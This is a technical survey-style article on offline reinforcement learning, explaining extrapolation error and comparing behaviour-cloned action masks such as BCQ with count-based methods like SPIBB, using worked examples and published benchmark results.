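# Restricting reinforcement-learning actions to what a behaviour-cloned policy would do: safety under distribution shift against lost performance

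## The rule and the problem it answers

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns, usually by trial and error, to make a series of decisions that earn as much numerical reward as possible. Where errors are dangerous or trials expensive, researchers use offline reinforcement learning, in which the program learns only from a fixed set of recorded decisions and outcomes. Programs trained this way tend to settle on actions that rarely appear in the records, because the estimated value of those actions is high and the records contain no evidence against it. A simple safeguard is to train a second model to imitate the recorded decisions, and to forbid every action that this model rates as unlikely. This can reduce performance, since the best action is sometimes rare in the records. Researchers disagree about how much performance is lost and how much protection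 the safeguard provides.

### Decisions, values and imitation

In each state s, the program takes an action a, which brings a reward r and leads to a new state s′. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, a tutorial article by Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), gives medical treatment as one example. The program observes symptoms and test results, chooses among the available tests and treatments, and learns from the histories of real patients whose physicians chose the actions. Letting a half-trained program try out treatments on patients would be unacceptable. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) adds a central bank that cannot experiment with interest rates, and a firm with ten years of transaction logs that wants a better pricing rule without running new experiments.

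A treatment that helps today may do harm next month, so the program has to look beyond the next reward. The value function, Q(s, a), is a learned estimate of the total future reward from taking action a in state s, with later rewards counting for less according to a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. With an accurate Q, choosing is easy: take the action with the highest value. The standard method for learning it, Q-learning, works through recorded transitions and moves each estimate Q(s, a) towards a target:

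target = r + γ · max Q(s′, a′), with the maximum taken over all actions a′ in the next state

The target is the reward that followed plus the discounted value of the best next action, so it depends partly on other estimates. This allows Q-learning to do better than the people whose decisions were recorded. If one physician began a course of treatment well and another finished a similar one well, the method can combine the good start with the good finish.

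The behaviour policy is the probability that whoever or whatever made the recorded decisions would take each action in each state. These probabilities are usually unknown, so engineers estimate them by behaviour cloning, a form of supervised learning. Given a state from the records, the model predicts a probability for each action, and training raises the probability of the recorded action. The resulting cloned policy takes no account of reward, so if used alone, it reproduces the habits in the records, including the bad ones.

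### Why the estimates fail on rare actions

A neural network returns a value for every action, whether or not the records contain it. For a common action, many recorded outcomes constrain the estimate. For an action that no physician took, the estimate depends entirely on how the network generalises from other cases, and it may be far too high or too low. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2019) established this problem experimentally in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, named it extrapolation error, and traced it to several related causes. The simplest is missing data. Another is that when outcomes are partly random, a limited sample gives a distorted picture of what follows an action. A third is that the network fits best for the states and actions that were common under the behaviour policy, while the new policy may favour others.

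Taking a maximum keeps overestimates and underestimates from cancelling out, because an overestimated action is more likely to have the highest estimate than an underestimated one. Suppose that all the actions in a state are equally good and that each estimate has a random error spread evenly between −1 and 1. The estimates are right on average, but the highest is too high by an average of (m − 1)/(m + 1), where m is the number of actions. With five actions the excess is 2/3. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, Guez and Silver, 2015) gives this example and also proves a bound that holds whatever the source of the errors. If the actions are equally good, the errors sum to zero and their mean square is C, then the highest estimate exceeds the true value by at least √(C/(m − 1)). Someone who picks the option with the highest estimate should therefore expect it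 to turn out worse than estimated, an effect decision analysts call the optimizer's curse, after the paper of that name by Smith and Winkler (2006).

In offline learning the problem is worse because the errors are also unequal, with rare actions having noisier value estimates. Suppose there are five equally good actions, four with exactly known values and one whose estimate has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. The uncertain action has the highest estimate whenever its error is positive, which is half the time, and then the estimate is too high by 0.8 on average. Maximising therefore favours that action only because its estimate is noisier.

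Each target contains a maximum over the next state's estimates, so an inflated value there raises the estimates for the actions that lead to that state, and then for the actions before those. *Deep Double Q-learning* (Nagarajan, White and Machado, 2025) describes this as a feedback loop. Its remedy, which develops an older one, is to train two value functions and use one to select the action and the other to evaluate it. This reduces the bias from maximising but cannot supply missing data, so two functions trained on the same records may both be wrong about an action that the records lack.

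A program that learns by trial and error can correct its own overestimates. When it tries an overrated action, it gets a poor result and lowers its estimate. A little overestimation can even be useful, because it encourages the program to explore. A program that learns from a fixed set of records can't try the action and get the poor result, so Fujimoto and colleagues conclude that nothing will ever correct the error in this setting.

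### Action shift and state shift

Distribution shift can involve unfamiliar actions or unfamiliar states, and restricting actions directly addresses only the first. Action shift means choosing unfamiliar actions in familiar states, as when a program recommends an untried drug for a common kind of patient. State shift means encountering states unlike those in the data, such as a patient with a combination of conditions that the hospital has never recorded.

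State shift and action shift cause harm at different times. As Levine and colleagues point out, training uses values only at states in the records, so state shift does not affect it. Action shift does, because the target takes the maximum over every action in the next state, including actions with no supporting data. State shift becomes a problem when the program is in use, because a policy that acts differently from the physicians will lead to different states, where its choices may be erratic.

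Pure imitation shows how much harm state shift can do by itself, because there is no value function to go wrong. Suppose a cloned policy errs in a fraction ε of the states it was trained on, and then has to make H decisions in a row. One mistake can lead to unfamiliar states, where the policy is likely to keep making mistakes until the end. The best general bound on the expected number of mistakes grows as H²ε. If the learner can instead collect the correct action for the states that its own policy reaches, the bound grows only as Hε. For an error rate of 1% and 100 decisions, the two expressions come to 100 and 1. These are worst cases, and in many tasks the policy makes fewer mistakes, but they explain why a policy that behaves well on familiar states may still behave badly in use.

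Keeping close to recorded behaviour gives some indirect protection against state shift, since a policy that acts much as the physicians did will mostly lead to patient states that they also saw. Levine and colleagues give a bound on state shift based on this closeness, but they call it very loose in practice and warn that staying close may greatly reduce performance.

### The masking rule

The rule in its usual form comes from Fujimoto, Conti and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*. Write G(a|s) for the probability that the cloned policy gives to action a in state s. Then:

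choose the action a with the highest Q(s, a), among those for which G(a|s) / max G(â|s) > τ

The denominator is the probability of the most probable action in that state, and τ (tau) is the threshold, a number between 0 and 1. The inequality is a mask that excludes every action whose ratio falls below τ, however high its estimated value. The mask doesn't affect the choice among the remaining actions, so an action that barely passes is treated the same as the most probable one.

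The same restriction applies during training, where the maximum in the Q-learning target is taken only over permitted actions. This matters as much as restricting actions at deployment. Applying the mask only after training would prevent the worst actions, but the values learned for permitted actions would still be inflated by the overestimated values of forbidden actions in the training targets.

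At τ = 0 the rule allows every action with nonzero probability and is ordinary Q-learning. As τ approaches 1, it allows only the most likely action, so the program imitates the recorded behaviour. (At exactly 1, the strict inequality would exclude even that action; Rawat avoids this by writing the rule with "at least".) A higher threshold therefore makes the program rely more on the records and less on the value function. Fujimoto, Conti and their co-authors set it at 0.3 in their tests on Atari video games.

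If the rule did not divide by the most likely action's probability, it could forbid every action in some states or permit rare ones in others. In a state with twenty equally likely actions, each has a probability of 0.05, so an absolute cut-off of 0.1 forbids them all. Lowering the cut-off to 0.04 would permit all twenty, but in a state where one action has a probability of 0.9, it would also permit another at 0.05, which the behaviour policy took eighteen times less often. The relative rule with τ = 0.3 permits all twenty actions in the first state and forbids the rare one in the second. If τ is below 1, the relative rule always permits at least one action, because the most likely action has a ratio of 1.

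Language models use the same device when they generate text word by word. In min-p sampling, a word (strictly a token, which may be part of a word) can be chosen only if its probability is at least a set fraction of the most likely word's. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives an example with a fraction of 10%, where the minimum probability is 0.08 if the most likely word has a probability of 0.8, and 0.005 if it has a probability of 0.05. An earlier method, described in *Contrastive Decoding* (2022), addresses something closer to the problem of unreliable values. It scores each word by how much more likely it is under a strong language model than under a weak one, and that score can be very high for a word that makes no sense in context. A relative cut-off on the strong model's probabilities removes such words before the scores are used. The score corresponds to Q, and the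 strong model to the cloned policy.

The relative rule allows more actions when the cloned policy is unsure. *Turning Up the Heat* (2024) counts this as a merit of min-p sampling, because variety is welcome in writing, but it is a weakness in a safety mask. Evenly spread probabilities may mean that the behaviour policy used many actions, or only that the cloned policy was trained on little relevant data, and the ratio is the same in both cases. Absolute definitions can instead be too strict. *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Ni, Jain and colleagues, 2026) defines support, the set of actions that the data covers in a state, as those whose share of the recorded decisions there exceeds a small fixed number ε. In a state that the data does not contain, the support is empty, so no action qualifies.

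Rawat found the weakness of the relative rule in a simulation of a retailer who sets one of ten prices for perishable stock. When recorded prices followed a recognisable pattern, a learner with the mask earned about 92% of the best possible return. When 90% of the recorded pricing was random, it earned 25.6%. Nearly every price was then about as common as every other, so the mask let nearly all of them through. A price could pass with almost no data behind it, because the simulation had 24,800 combinations of state and price but only 10,000 recorded decisions, which left more than half of the combinations with no record at all.

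### An example with five actions

Suppose that in some state the cloned policy and the value function give the following figures.

| Action | Cloned probability | Ratio to the likeliest | Estimated value Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 1.00 | 4 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.60 | 5 |
| C | 0.12 | 0.24 | 6.5 |
| D | 0.07 | 0.14 | 7 |
| E | 0.01 | 0.02 | 12 |

The estimates rise as the actions become rarer. The behaviour policy may have been poor, or the estimates for rarer actions may be less reliable and the high ones stand out. We can't tell which from the table alone. At τ = 0.3, only A and B pass, and the program chooses B. At τ = 0.1, C and D also pass, and it chooses D. At τ = 0.01, all the actions pass, and it chooses E.

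Whether E is worth choosing depends on how likely its estimate is to be right. If the records hold 200 decisions in this state, about 100 are A and two are E. The error of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of observations, so sampling noise alone would make E's estimate about seven times as uncertain as A's. For simplicity, suppose that the other estimates are sound, and that E is worth 12 if its estimate is right and 1 if the estimate is an artefact. If p is the probability that the estimate is right, E is worth 12p + 1 × (1 − p), or 1 + 11p, on average. This exceeds B's value of 5 only if p is above 4/11, about 36%.

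Someone who sets τ at 0.3 is therefore acting as if p, the chance that E's estimate is right, were below 36%. They are also ruling out D. If D's estimate of 7 might likewise be an artefact, with a true value of 1, ruling it out makes sense only if they think the chance that the estimate is right is below two-thirds. Someone who sets τ at 0.01 is acting as if p were above 6/11, about 55%. This is higher than 36% because the alternative to E is now D rather than B. Choosing a threshold therefore implies a belief about how reliable Q is on rare actions, whether or not the person choosing it thought of it that way.

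The break-even point depends on what happens when the estimate is wrong. If the artefact were worth −50 instead of 1, as with a serious injury, E would beat B only with p above 89%. The mask depends only on how common an action is, not on the size of the possible gain or harm. For the general problem, Smith and Winkler recommend a finer method, which they call "disciplined skepticism", a Bayesian correction that adjusts estimates before anyone compares them. The mask instead leaves estimates unchanged for actions that pass the cut-off and excludes all other actions.

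The calculations so far also consider only one choice. If E's value is an artefact, unmasked training passes the error back to the states that lead to this one. With no immediate reward and γ = 0.99, the target for the preceding action is 11.88, compared with 4.95 under the mask at τ = 0.3.

Researchers disagree about whether to forbid rare actions outright. Defenders of a ban hold that a value estimate with no data behind it should be given no weight, and that only a ban reliably prevents maximisation from selecting it. Others accept a ban but would base it on the number of records behind an action instead of its likelihood. *SMAC* (2026) lists the main alternatives in offline learning, which include training the policy to stay near the data and lowering the estimated values of unfamiliar actions, which discourages those actions without ruling them out. Another approach is to draw a few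 candidates from the cloned policy and keep the best. Supporters of the quantilizer, which picks at random from the top fraction of such candidates, worry instead that the reward itself may be wrong, in which case maximising even a perfect Q would be dangerous. Other researchers object to all of these approaches because they think caution already sacrifices too much performance. *Beyond Penalization* (2026) found that on data of middling quality, helpful unfamiliar actions well outnumbered harmful ones, and Ni and colleagues argue that a system that will go on learning in use should keep such actions available.

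## The case for a hard mask

The main argument for banning unfamiliar actions comes from Fujimoto and colleagues. A program can estimate values accurately only where it has data, so they propose keeping it to states and actions like those in the records. They want it to choose actions close to the recorded ones, reach states that also appear in the records, and earn a high value. The first aim takes priority because the program cannot evaluate the other two without nearby data.

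This ordering favours banning actions that stray too far from the data over weighing closeness to the data against estimated value. With weighing, a high enough estimate would justify any departure from the data, and the highest estimates are often the least reliable.

### Three tests on a simulated robot

Fujimoto and colleagues tested whether a standard algorithm can learn from data that another agent collected. They used Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, and DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient), which handles actions that vary continuously, such as the force at a joint. In each test, one DDPG agent controlled the robot and a second learned only from the first agent's data.

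In the "final buffer" test, the first agent trained for a million steps, with a lot of random noise in its actions to make the data varied. The second agent then learned from all of that data. In the "concurrent" test, the two agents trained side by side on the same data, with less noise. In the "imitation" test, a fully trained agent supplied a million steps of expert behaviour.

The second agent did much worse than the first in all three tests. In the final buffer test, its value estimates were very unstable despite the data's wide coverage. Given expert data, it soon learned to take actions that the expert would not have taken, and its value estimates diverged. The concurrent result is the most surprising, because there was a large performance gap in every trial even though the two agents had the same algorithm and the same data. They differed only in their initial network weights and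 in which of them controlled the robot.

In *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021) repeated the concurrent test on 57 Atari games, and the second agent generally failed again. The two agents tended to agree on the values of the actions the first agent usually took and to disagree on the rest. After 100 million steps, they preferred different actions in more than 75% of states, on average. In about 12 of the games, the second agent also greatly overestimated some values, and the overestimates grew during training.

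### How an error spreads

Kumar (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning from Static Datasets*, gives an inequality for the way errors pass through the value update:

error(s, a) ≤ new error(s, a) + γ · max over a′ of the expected previous error(s′, a′)

The error in an estimate is at most the error from the latest update plus the discounted worst error among the next actions. Errors on unrecorded actions, which training never directly corrects, can therefore pass back to earlier states. If every update adds an error of 1 and γ is 0.99, the bound rises towards 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 100. A mask limits the maximum to actions that the data covers, where each update should add little error.

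Collecting more data of the same narrow kind does not help. Kumar trained a standard algorithm on between 1,000 and 1 million steps of expert recordings from HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. Even with the most data, the algorithm estimated very high values and earned negative returns. Data from a random policy did much less damage, which fits the diagnosis, because a random policy leaves no action unfamiliar.

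Ostrovski and colleagues found that the value update is only part of the problem. They gave the second agent the first agent's training targets, which were good enough for the first agent to learn well. The second agent then stopped overestimating relative to the first, but it still failed in all but the easiest games. In another test, they froze a trained agent and let a copy of it go on learning from the original's play. The copy's performance soon collapsed, even when it learned by plain regression on the observed returns, with no maximum in the target. They conclude that the main cause is the network's tendency to generalise wrongly to actions that are rare in the data, and that the value update amplifies the resulting errors.

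If Ostrovski and colleagues are right, masking only the training targets would not be enough. Good targets did not stop the network from misjudging rare actions, so an agent free to choose any action once deployed might still pick one of them. They did not test a mask. They did find that the second agent improved a great deal when 10–20% of its data came from its own play, and caught up completely when half did, but an agent trained offline cannot collect such data.

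### What the theorems guarantee

Fujimoto and colleagues give a small example in which records of perfect behaviour lead to a bad policy. There are two states and two actions, pressing and resting. Pressing in the first state earns 1, and everything else earns 0. The records contain one press in the first state and one rest in the second. An older learning method estimates an action's value by averaging its recorded outcomes in similar states. With only one record of each action, it must give each action the same value in both states. At γ = 0.9, these values are 5.26 for pressing and 4.74 for resting, so the program presses in both states. If it could choose only actions recorded in its current state, it would rest in the second state and behave perfectly.

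Their theorems generalise this to any environment small enough for a table to hold a separate value for each state and action. The proofs compare the real environment with a recorded environment, in which each action leads to each next state as often as it did in the data. Q-learning on fixed records finds the best policy for the recorded environment. A policy's value estimates are exact under every possible reward function if and only if the two environments have the same transition probabilities wherever that policy goes.

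In a deterministic environment, an action in a given state always has the same result, so one record is enough to establish it. A policy's value estimates are therefore exact for every reward function if and only if the policy never leaves the recorded state-action pairs. (Under one particular reward function, a policy that leaves the data might still have correct estimates by luck.) If the records consist of complete episodes, the program can always find a policy that stays within the data from a recorded starting state. Q-learning restricted to recorded actions then converges to the best such policy, which does at least as well as the behaviour policy from any recorded state. Unlike the guarantee for ordinary Q-learning, this one does not require data on every state and action.

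The guarantee applies to a mask that permits every recorded action. A mask with a threshold permits fewer and can do worse than the behaviour policy, even in a deterministic environment. Suppose the behaviour policy takes action A 90% of the time and action B 10% of the time, and that A is worth 0 and B is worth 100. The behaviour policy earns 10 on average. B's probability is 0.11 times A's, so a mask with τ = 0.3 forbids it, and the program earns 0.

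Exactness also fails when outcomes are random, because a few records are not enough to estimate the true probabilities reliably. Take an action that gains 1 nine times in ten and otherwise loses 20, for an average loss of 1.1. With five records, there is a 59% chance that none of them includes the loss, and the program will then value the action at 1. A mask does not prevent this error if the action is common enough to pass. The mask also ignores how rare the state itself is, which has led other researchers to count records instead.

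With a neural network in place of the table, an update for one action changes the estimates for others, so even recorded actions can have wrong values. The cloned policy is an approximation too, and may misjudge which actions the data contains. Kumar points out that the theorems of Fujimoto and colleagues assume a table and no such errors, and derives a bound that allows for them. In simplified form:

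long-run loss ≤ γ/(1 − γ)² · C · δ + α/(1 − γ)

Here δ is the error in each value update, C measures how far the permitted policies can stray from the data, and α is the most value a single update can lose because the mask forbids good actions. A stricter mask lowers C and raises α. At γ = 0.99 the bound multiplies C · δ by 9,900 and α by 100, so it is far too loose to predict actual losses, but it still describes the trade-off.

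Kumar uses this analysis to argue for limiting which actions a policy may take, rather than requiring it to take them about as often as the behaviour policy did. If the recorded behaviour was nearly random, a policy that had to resemble it would be nearly random too, even where there was enough data to learn a good one. A mask would let the policy choose the best of the recorded actions every time.

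### Batch-constrained Q-learning

A robot's joint forces vary continuously, so a program cannot list every action and compare each with a threshold. Fujimoto and colleagues' batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ) instead generates plausible actions and chooses among them.

The first component, which serves as the cloned policy, is a variational autoencoder, a generative model made of two networks trained together. One network turns a recorded state and action into a set of numbers with some randomness in them, and the other reconstructs the action from those numbers and the state. After training, the program feeds random numbers and a new state into the second network, which outputs an action like those in the data. The program keeps the random numbers between −0.5 and 0.5 to make unusual actions less likely.

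To act, the program draws n = 10 candidate actions from this model. Another network, the perturbation model, adjusts each candidate by at most Φ in either direction to raise its estimated value, Q. The program then takes the adjusted candidate with the highest Q. The adjustment lets the program reach good actions near the recorded ones without a very large number of draws.

Training uses the same procedure to find the best next action for the target. BCQ has two Q-networks, and for each candidate it combines their estimates with a weight λ of 0.75 on the lower one:

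combined value = 0.75 × lower estimate + 0.25 × higher estimate

If the networks give 4 and 10, the combined value is 5.5, below their average of 7. If both give 7, the combined value is 7. The two estimates are more likely to differ where data is scarce, so the weighting discourages actions that lead to unfamiliar states. This gives BCQ some protection against state shift.

The number of candidates, n, and the limit on adjustment, Φ, determine how strict the restriction is. The program imitates the data when it has one candidate and no adjustment, and approaches ordinary Q-learning as the candidates become very numerous and the adjustment unlimited. Sampling candidates is looser than a true mask because rare actions sometimes appear among them. An action the generative model produces 1% of the time has about a 10% chance of appearing in ten draws. Later methods built on the sampling step.

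Fujimoto and colleagues tested BCQ on Hopper and two other simulated robots. BCQ was the only method that matched or beat the behaviour policy in every task, and its value estimates stayed stable. As expected, plain behaviour cloning did better on expert data. In another task, the data came from an expert that acted at random 30% of the time and had noise in its other actions. Imitation and standard reinforcement learning both did poorly, while BCQ did much better than the noisy expert.

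Two further experiments support restricting actions directly. When the researchers increased Φ on expert data, performance fell and the value estimates became less stable. They also tried to avoid uncertain actions without a generative model. They trained four or ten value networks and had the policy choose actions on which the networks agreed. The value estimates were stable, but the policy strayed from the expert's actions and did worse than BCQ. They note that a larger set of networks might have worked but would have required a lot of computation.

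Even in these tests, BCQ's value estimates for HalfCheetah sometimes became unstable after 750,000 or more updates when its settings were slightly different, perhaps because the generative model had begun to produce actions unlike those in the data. BCQ still performed well in those runs, which Fujimoto and colleagues attributed to its resemblance to imitation. Kumar, who developed a rival method, found that BCQ did well on expert data but poorly on data from a random policy, where he judged its restriction too strict.

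### The discrete version and the Atari test

The tutorial *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats the restriction to plausible actions as the important idea in BCQ and the exact architecture as secondary. The discrete version supports this view, since it keeps the restriction but drops most of the architecture. Atari games have few enough actions for a network to output a probability for each, so Fujimoto, Conti and colleagues replaced the sampling and perturbation with the relative threshold τ.

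At each update, the Q-network selects the permitted action with the highest value in the next state, and an older copy of the network estimates that action's value for the target. The cloned policy trains at the same time and shares the Q-network's image-processing layers. The same mask limits which actions the agent can choose during play.

This version was tested on nine Atari games. An agent trained by ordinary trial and error for 10 million steps, which left it only partly trained, and then recorded 10 million new transitions. In 80% of episodes it acted at random a fifth of the time, and in the rest it almost never did. Several algorithms, including BCQ, then learned from these transitions. BCQ's τ was set to 0.3 after little tuning.

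BCQ beat every other offline method in all nine games. Even the best of the standard algorithms generally did worse than the behaviour policy with its random actions included. KL-control, which penalises departures from a cloned policy, often started well and then failed as its value estimates diverged, though it performed well in the two games where they did not. The researchers say more tuning might have kept it stable, so the result is only modest evidence that a hard mask works better than a penalty.

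On most games, however, BCQ only matched the behaviour policy without its random actions. Fujimoto, Conti and colleagues call this closer to "robust imitation" than to true reinforcement learning from fixed data. The threshold may explain much of the result. If episodes were of similar length, about 16% of the recorded actions were random. In a game with six actions, an accurate cloned policy would then give the agent's preferred action a probability of about 0.87 and each of the others about 0.03. The ratio of each alternative's probability to the preferred action's would also be about 0.03, a tenth of the threshold, so the mask would forbid all the alternatives. BCQ could then improve on the agent only in states where the cloned policy was unsure what the agent preferred.

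The test also favoured restriction because all the data came from one agent at a fixed stage of training. Other researchers had trained standard algorithms on 50 million transitions from an agent's entire training history, and those algorithms did about as well as agents that learn by trial and error. A mask helps less when the data includes the results of many different actions.

### Human demonstrations

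People are less consistent than trained agents, and BCQ has done much worse on their data. Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2021) compared six methods on simulated robot arms in *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation*. Some of the data came from agents at various stages of training, and some from people who operated the arms remotely. The tasks included lifting a cube (Lift), moving a can to a bin (Can) and fitting a square nut onto a rod (Square). The table gives success rates in per cent for four of the methods. They include behaviour cloning with memory, which also uses earlier observations, and conservative Q-learning (CQL), which lowers the estimated values of unfamiliar actions.

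| Task and source of data | Cloning | Cloning with memory | BCQ | CQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lift, trained agents | 65.3 | 70.7 | 91.3 | 64.0 |
| Can, trained agents | 64.7 | 68.7 | 75.3 | 1.3 |
| Can, one skilled operator | 95.3 | 100.0 | 88.7 | 38.0 |
| Square, one skilled operator | 78.7 | 84.0 | 50.0 | 5.3 |
| Can, six operators of mixed skill | 86.0 | 100.0 | 62.7 | 22.0 |
| Square, six operators of mixed skill | 52.7 | 78.0 | 14.0 | 0.7 |
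| Can, paired successes and failures | 64.0 | 70.0 | 44.7 | 6.0 |

The last row is the most damaging for BCQ. For each of 100 starting positions, one operator recorded a success and a deliberate failure, in which the can landed outside the bin. Cloning doesn't use reward, so it imitates both, while a method with a value function should learn to avoid the failures. BCQ still succeeded less often than cloning. In another comparison, adding 100 demonstrations by the least skilled operators to 100 by the best lowered BCQ's success rate on Can from 62% to 48%, while cloning with memory went from 99% to 100%.

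Mandlekar and colleagues suggest that people act partly on memory, which BCQ can't take into account because it uses only the current observation. This can't be the whole explanation, since plain cloning has the same limitation and equalled or beat BCQ on every human data set. The restriction on actions isn't clearly to blame either, because CQL has no such restriction and did even worse. These tests also used the continuous version of BCQ, so they provide little evidence about a discrete mask with an accurate cloned policy.

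The comparison depends on strong imitation results, and a later replication supports them. *The Relative Value of Demonstration Data* (2026) retrained cloning with memory on several of the Can and Square data sets and obtained success rates within 7 percentage points of the published ones. It did not retest BCQ.

### Use in 2025 and 2026

BCQ is no longer a standard baseline in research on general-purpose offline algorithms. *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists three canonical methods, none of them BCQ: CQL; TD3+BC, which adds an imitation term to a standard algorithm; and implicit Q-learning, which avoids estimating values for unrecorded actions. *Fast and Highly Expressive Policy Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also omits BCQ and compares its method mainly with newer ones that use more flexible generative models.

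BCQ is still common in applied work. *Beyond Static LLM Policies* (2025) includes the discrete version among its baselines for recommender systems. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Warehouse SLAM Throughput Control* (Li, Benosman and colleagues, 2026) tested three methods for controlling how fast Amazon's machines label packages. It estimated that BCQ would improve long-term reward by 10.5% over existing practice, compared with 23.0% for CQL and 9.9% for TD3+BC. BCQ's results varied least between training runs. All these figures are estimates from historical logs, and the researchers did not try the policies in a live warehouse.

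Medical researchers still use the mask. Sun and Tang (2025), in *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, used discrete BCQ to learn from intensive-care records, with 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses as the possible actions. They chose it because testing new treatments on patients is not feasible, and a policy should not extrapolate to treatments that are not in the records. Their mask removed every dose combination whose estimated probability fell below a cut-off, and they tried eight cut-offs.

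They also compared two ways of building the cloned policy, which limits the treatments the program may consider. One was a neural network. The other used the most similar recorded cases to estimate what clinicians would do, and stayed fixed while the value function trained. The fixed version, combined with decisions every one or two hours instead of the usual four, gave the best and most stable results overall, though these too are estimates from past records.

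## Masking by the amount of data rather than by likelihood

BCQ's mask depends on how often the behaviour policy chose an action in a given state, relative to the alternatives. Other researchers would base the restriction on how many times the records show that action in that state, because the number of records limits how accurate a value estimate can be. The two measures can disagree. Suppose one state appears only twice in the records, with a different action each time. Each action has an estimated probability of 0.5 and passes any relative threshold, although only one recorded outcome supports it. Another state appears 100,000 times, and the behaviour policy took a certain action on 500 of those visits, a probability of 0.005. If the most likely action there has a probability of 0.9, the ratio is under 0.006, and a mask with τ = 0.3 forbids the rarer action. Yet if outcomes vary equally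 in both cases, the average of 500 outcomes has a sampling error about 22 times smaller than that of a single outcome.

If the cloned policy is a neural network, its estimate for a state also depends on data from similar states, so it might not return exactly 0.5 for the state with two visits. Its output would still not show how much data it was based on.

### Keeping the old policy where data is scarce

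*Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2019) introduced SPIBB, the best-known count-based method. It aims to find a new policy that, with high probability, does at least about as well as an existing one, the baseline. The baseline is normally also the behaviour policy that produced the records. SPIBB assumes that engineers know the baseline's exact probabilities, as they would when improving a program they already run.

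SPIBB counts how often each state-action pair occurs in the records and marks a pair as rare if it occurs fewer than N∧ times. It then builds a model of the environment from the recorded frequencies of outcomes. Starting from the baseline, it repeatedly estimates the value of each action in this model and revises the policy, until the policy stops changing. In each revision, a rare action keeps the probability it has under the baseline, and all the remaining probability goes to the well-sampled action with the highest estimated value.

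Laroche and his co-authors illustrate one revision with four actions. The last column of the table belongs to a variant of the method.

| Action | Estimated value | Data | Baseline | SPIBB | Variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | rare | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | enough | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | enough | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 4 | rare | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

A relative mask with τ = 0.3 would allow actions 2, 3 and 4, and the program would choose action 4 every time, based on an estimate from too little data. SPIBB takes action 4 a fifth of the time, as the baseline did, and moves action 2's probability to action 3.

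SPIBB continues to take rare actions that it cannot evaluate, because forbidding them would also change the policy, with effects that are just as hard to estimate. If physicians use an emergency treatment in one case out of 500, a policy that never uses it might do much worse than they did. SPIBB's proof groups each well-sampled action with any rare actions that the baseline takes before the next free choice. The records contain enough examples of the whole group to estimate its average result, but not enough to estimate the result of each rare action in it. This reasoning requires that the baseline produced the data.

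The resulting guarantee is that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the new policy's true performance is no more than ζ below the baseline's, where

ζ = 4V/(1 − γ) · √((2/N∧) · log(2 · S · A · 2^S / δ)) − estimated improvement

V is the largest possible return, S and A are the numbers of states and actions, and the estimated improvement is how much higher the new policy's return is than the baseline's in the model. Quadrupling N∧ halves the first term, but it also leaves fewer actions where the new policy can differ from the baseline, so the estimated improvement shrinks. Earlier guarantees of this kind needed enough records of every state-action pair in the environment, while SPIBB needs them only for the pairs where it departs from the baseline.

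Because of the factor 2^S, the number of records needed per pair grows roughly in proportion to the number of states. In *More for Less*, Wienhöft, Suilen and colleagues (2023) reduced this to logarithmic growth without changing the algorithm. Their proof replaces each transition that has many possible outcomes with a series of two-way branches, which are easier to estimate. They also note that the theoretical requirement is often too large to use in practice, so researchers tune N∧ instead. A tuned N∧ may work well, but the formula then gives only a weak guarantee.

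The variant in the last column of the table may lower the probability of a rare action but never raise it. Here it drops action 1 because the action's estimated value is low. It loses the guarantee because it relies on estimates for rare actions to decide which to drop. In most of the tests by Laroche and colleagues, however, it was safer and better on average than the original.

### Tests of SPIBB

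The first test was a grid of 25 squares in which the program had to reach the opposite corner. Each move went in the intended direction 75% of the time and in another direction otherwise. The baseline scored 0.4 and the best possible policy 0.6. The researchers generated 100,000 datasets for each setting, trained a policy on each, and reported the average score and the average over the worst 1% of runs.

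Unrestricted learning beat the baseline on average, but it fairly often produced a disastrous policy, sometimes even from very large data sets. The baseline took some actions so rarely that they appeared only once or twice in a large data set, and a lucky outcome could make such an action look excellent. SPIBB's worst runs stayed at or above the baseline, except when N∧ was low and the records covered only ten episodes. With N∧ = 20 it was more cautious but still scored close to the best possible on large data sets. A rival method that subtracts a penalty for rarely tried actions did as well as the SPIBB variant on average, but its worst runs on small data sets fell below the baseline. It also worked only in a narrow range of settings. At a penalty weight of 0.002 it behaved like unrestricted learning, and at 0.004 it stayed where data was plentiful and ignored the goal.

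Laroche and colleagues then collected the data with a random policy while keeping the old baseline, which breaks an assumption of the proof. SPIBB still did better than its competitors, but it was no longer completely safe when N∧ was 10 or less and the dataset had at most 20 episodes. The original algorithm did slightly better than the variant in this test. They explain that the variant normally benefits from the baseline's tendency to choose better-than-average actions, which the random policy lacks.

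Another test used randomly generated environments with 50 states and four actions, and baselines of varying quality. With a poor baseline, SPIBB was too cautious on small data sets. Unrestricted learning and the penalty method were safer and did better on average, since almost any change was an improvement. SPIBB caught up as the data grew. With a very good baseline, only the SPIBB methods avoided serious losses in the worst 1% of runs. Because SPIBB falls back on the baseline, it suits an organisation whose existing policy already works well.

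The last test replaced the table with a neural network. A simulated helicopter had nine thrust combinations, and its reward depended on where it left a marked area, or was −1 if it went too fast. Position and velocity vary continuously, so the same state almost never occurs twice and exact counts are useless. The researchers instead used a pseudo-count, which includes similar states at a reduced weight. Each record of the same action adds 1 minus its distance from the current state, or nothing if the distance exceeds 1. If an action has records at distances of 0.2, 0.5 and 1.4, its pseudo-count is 0.8 + 0.5 + 0 = 1.3.

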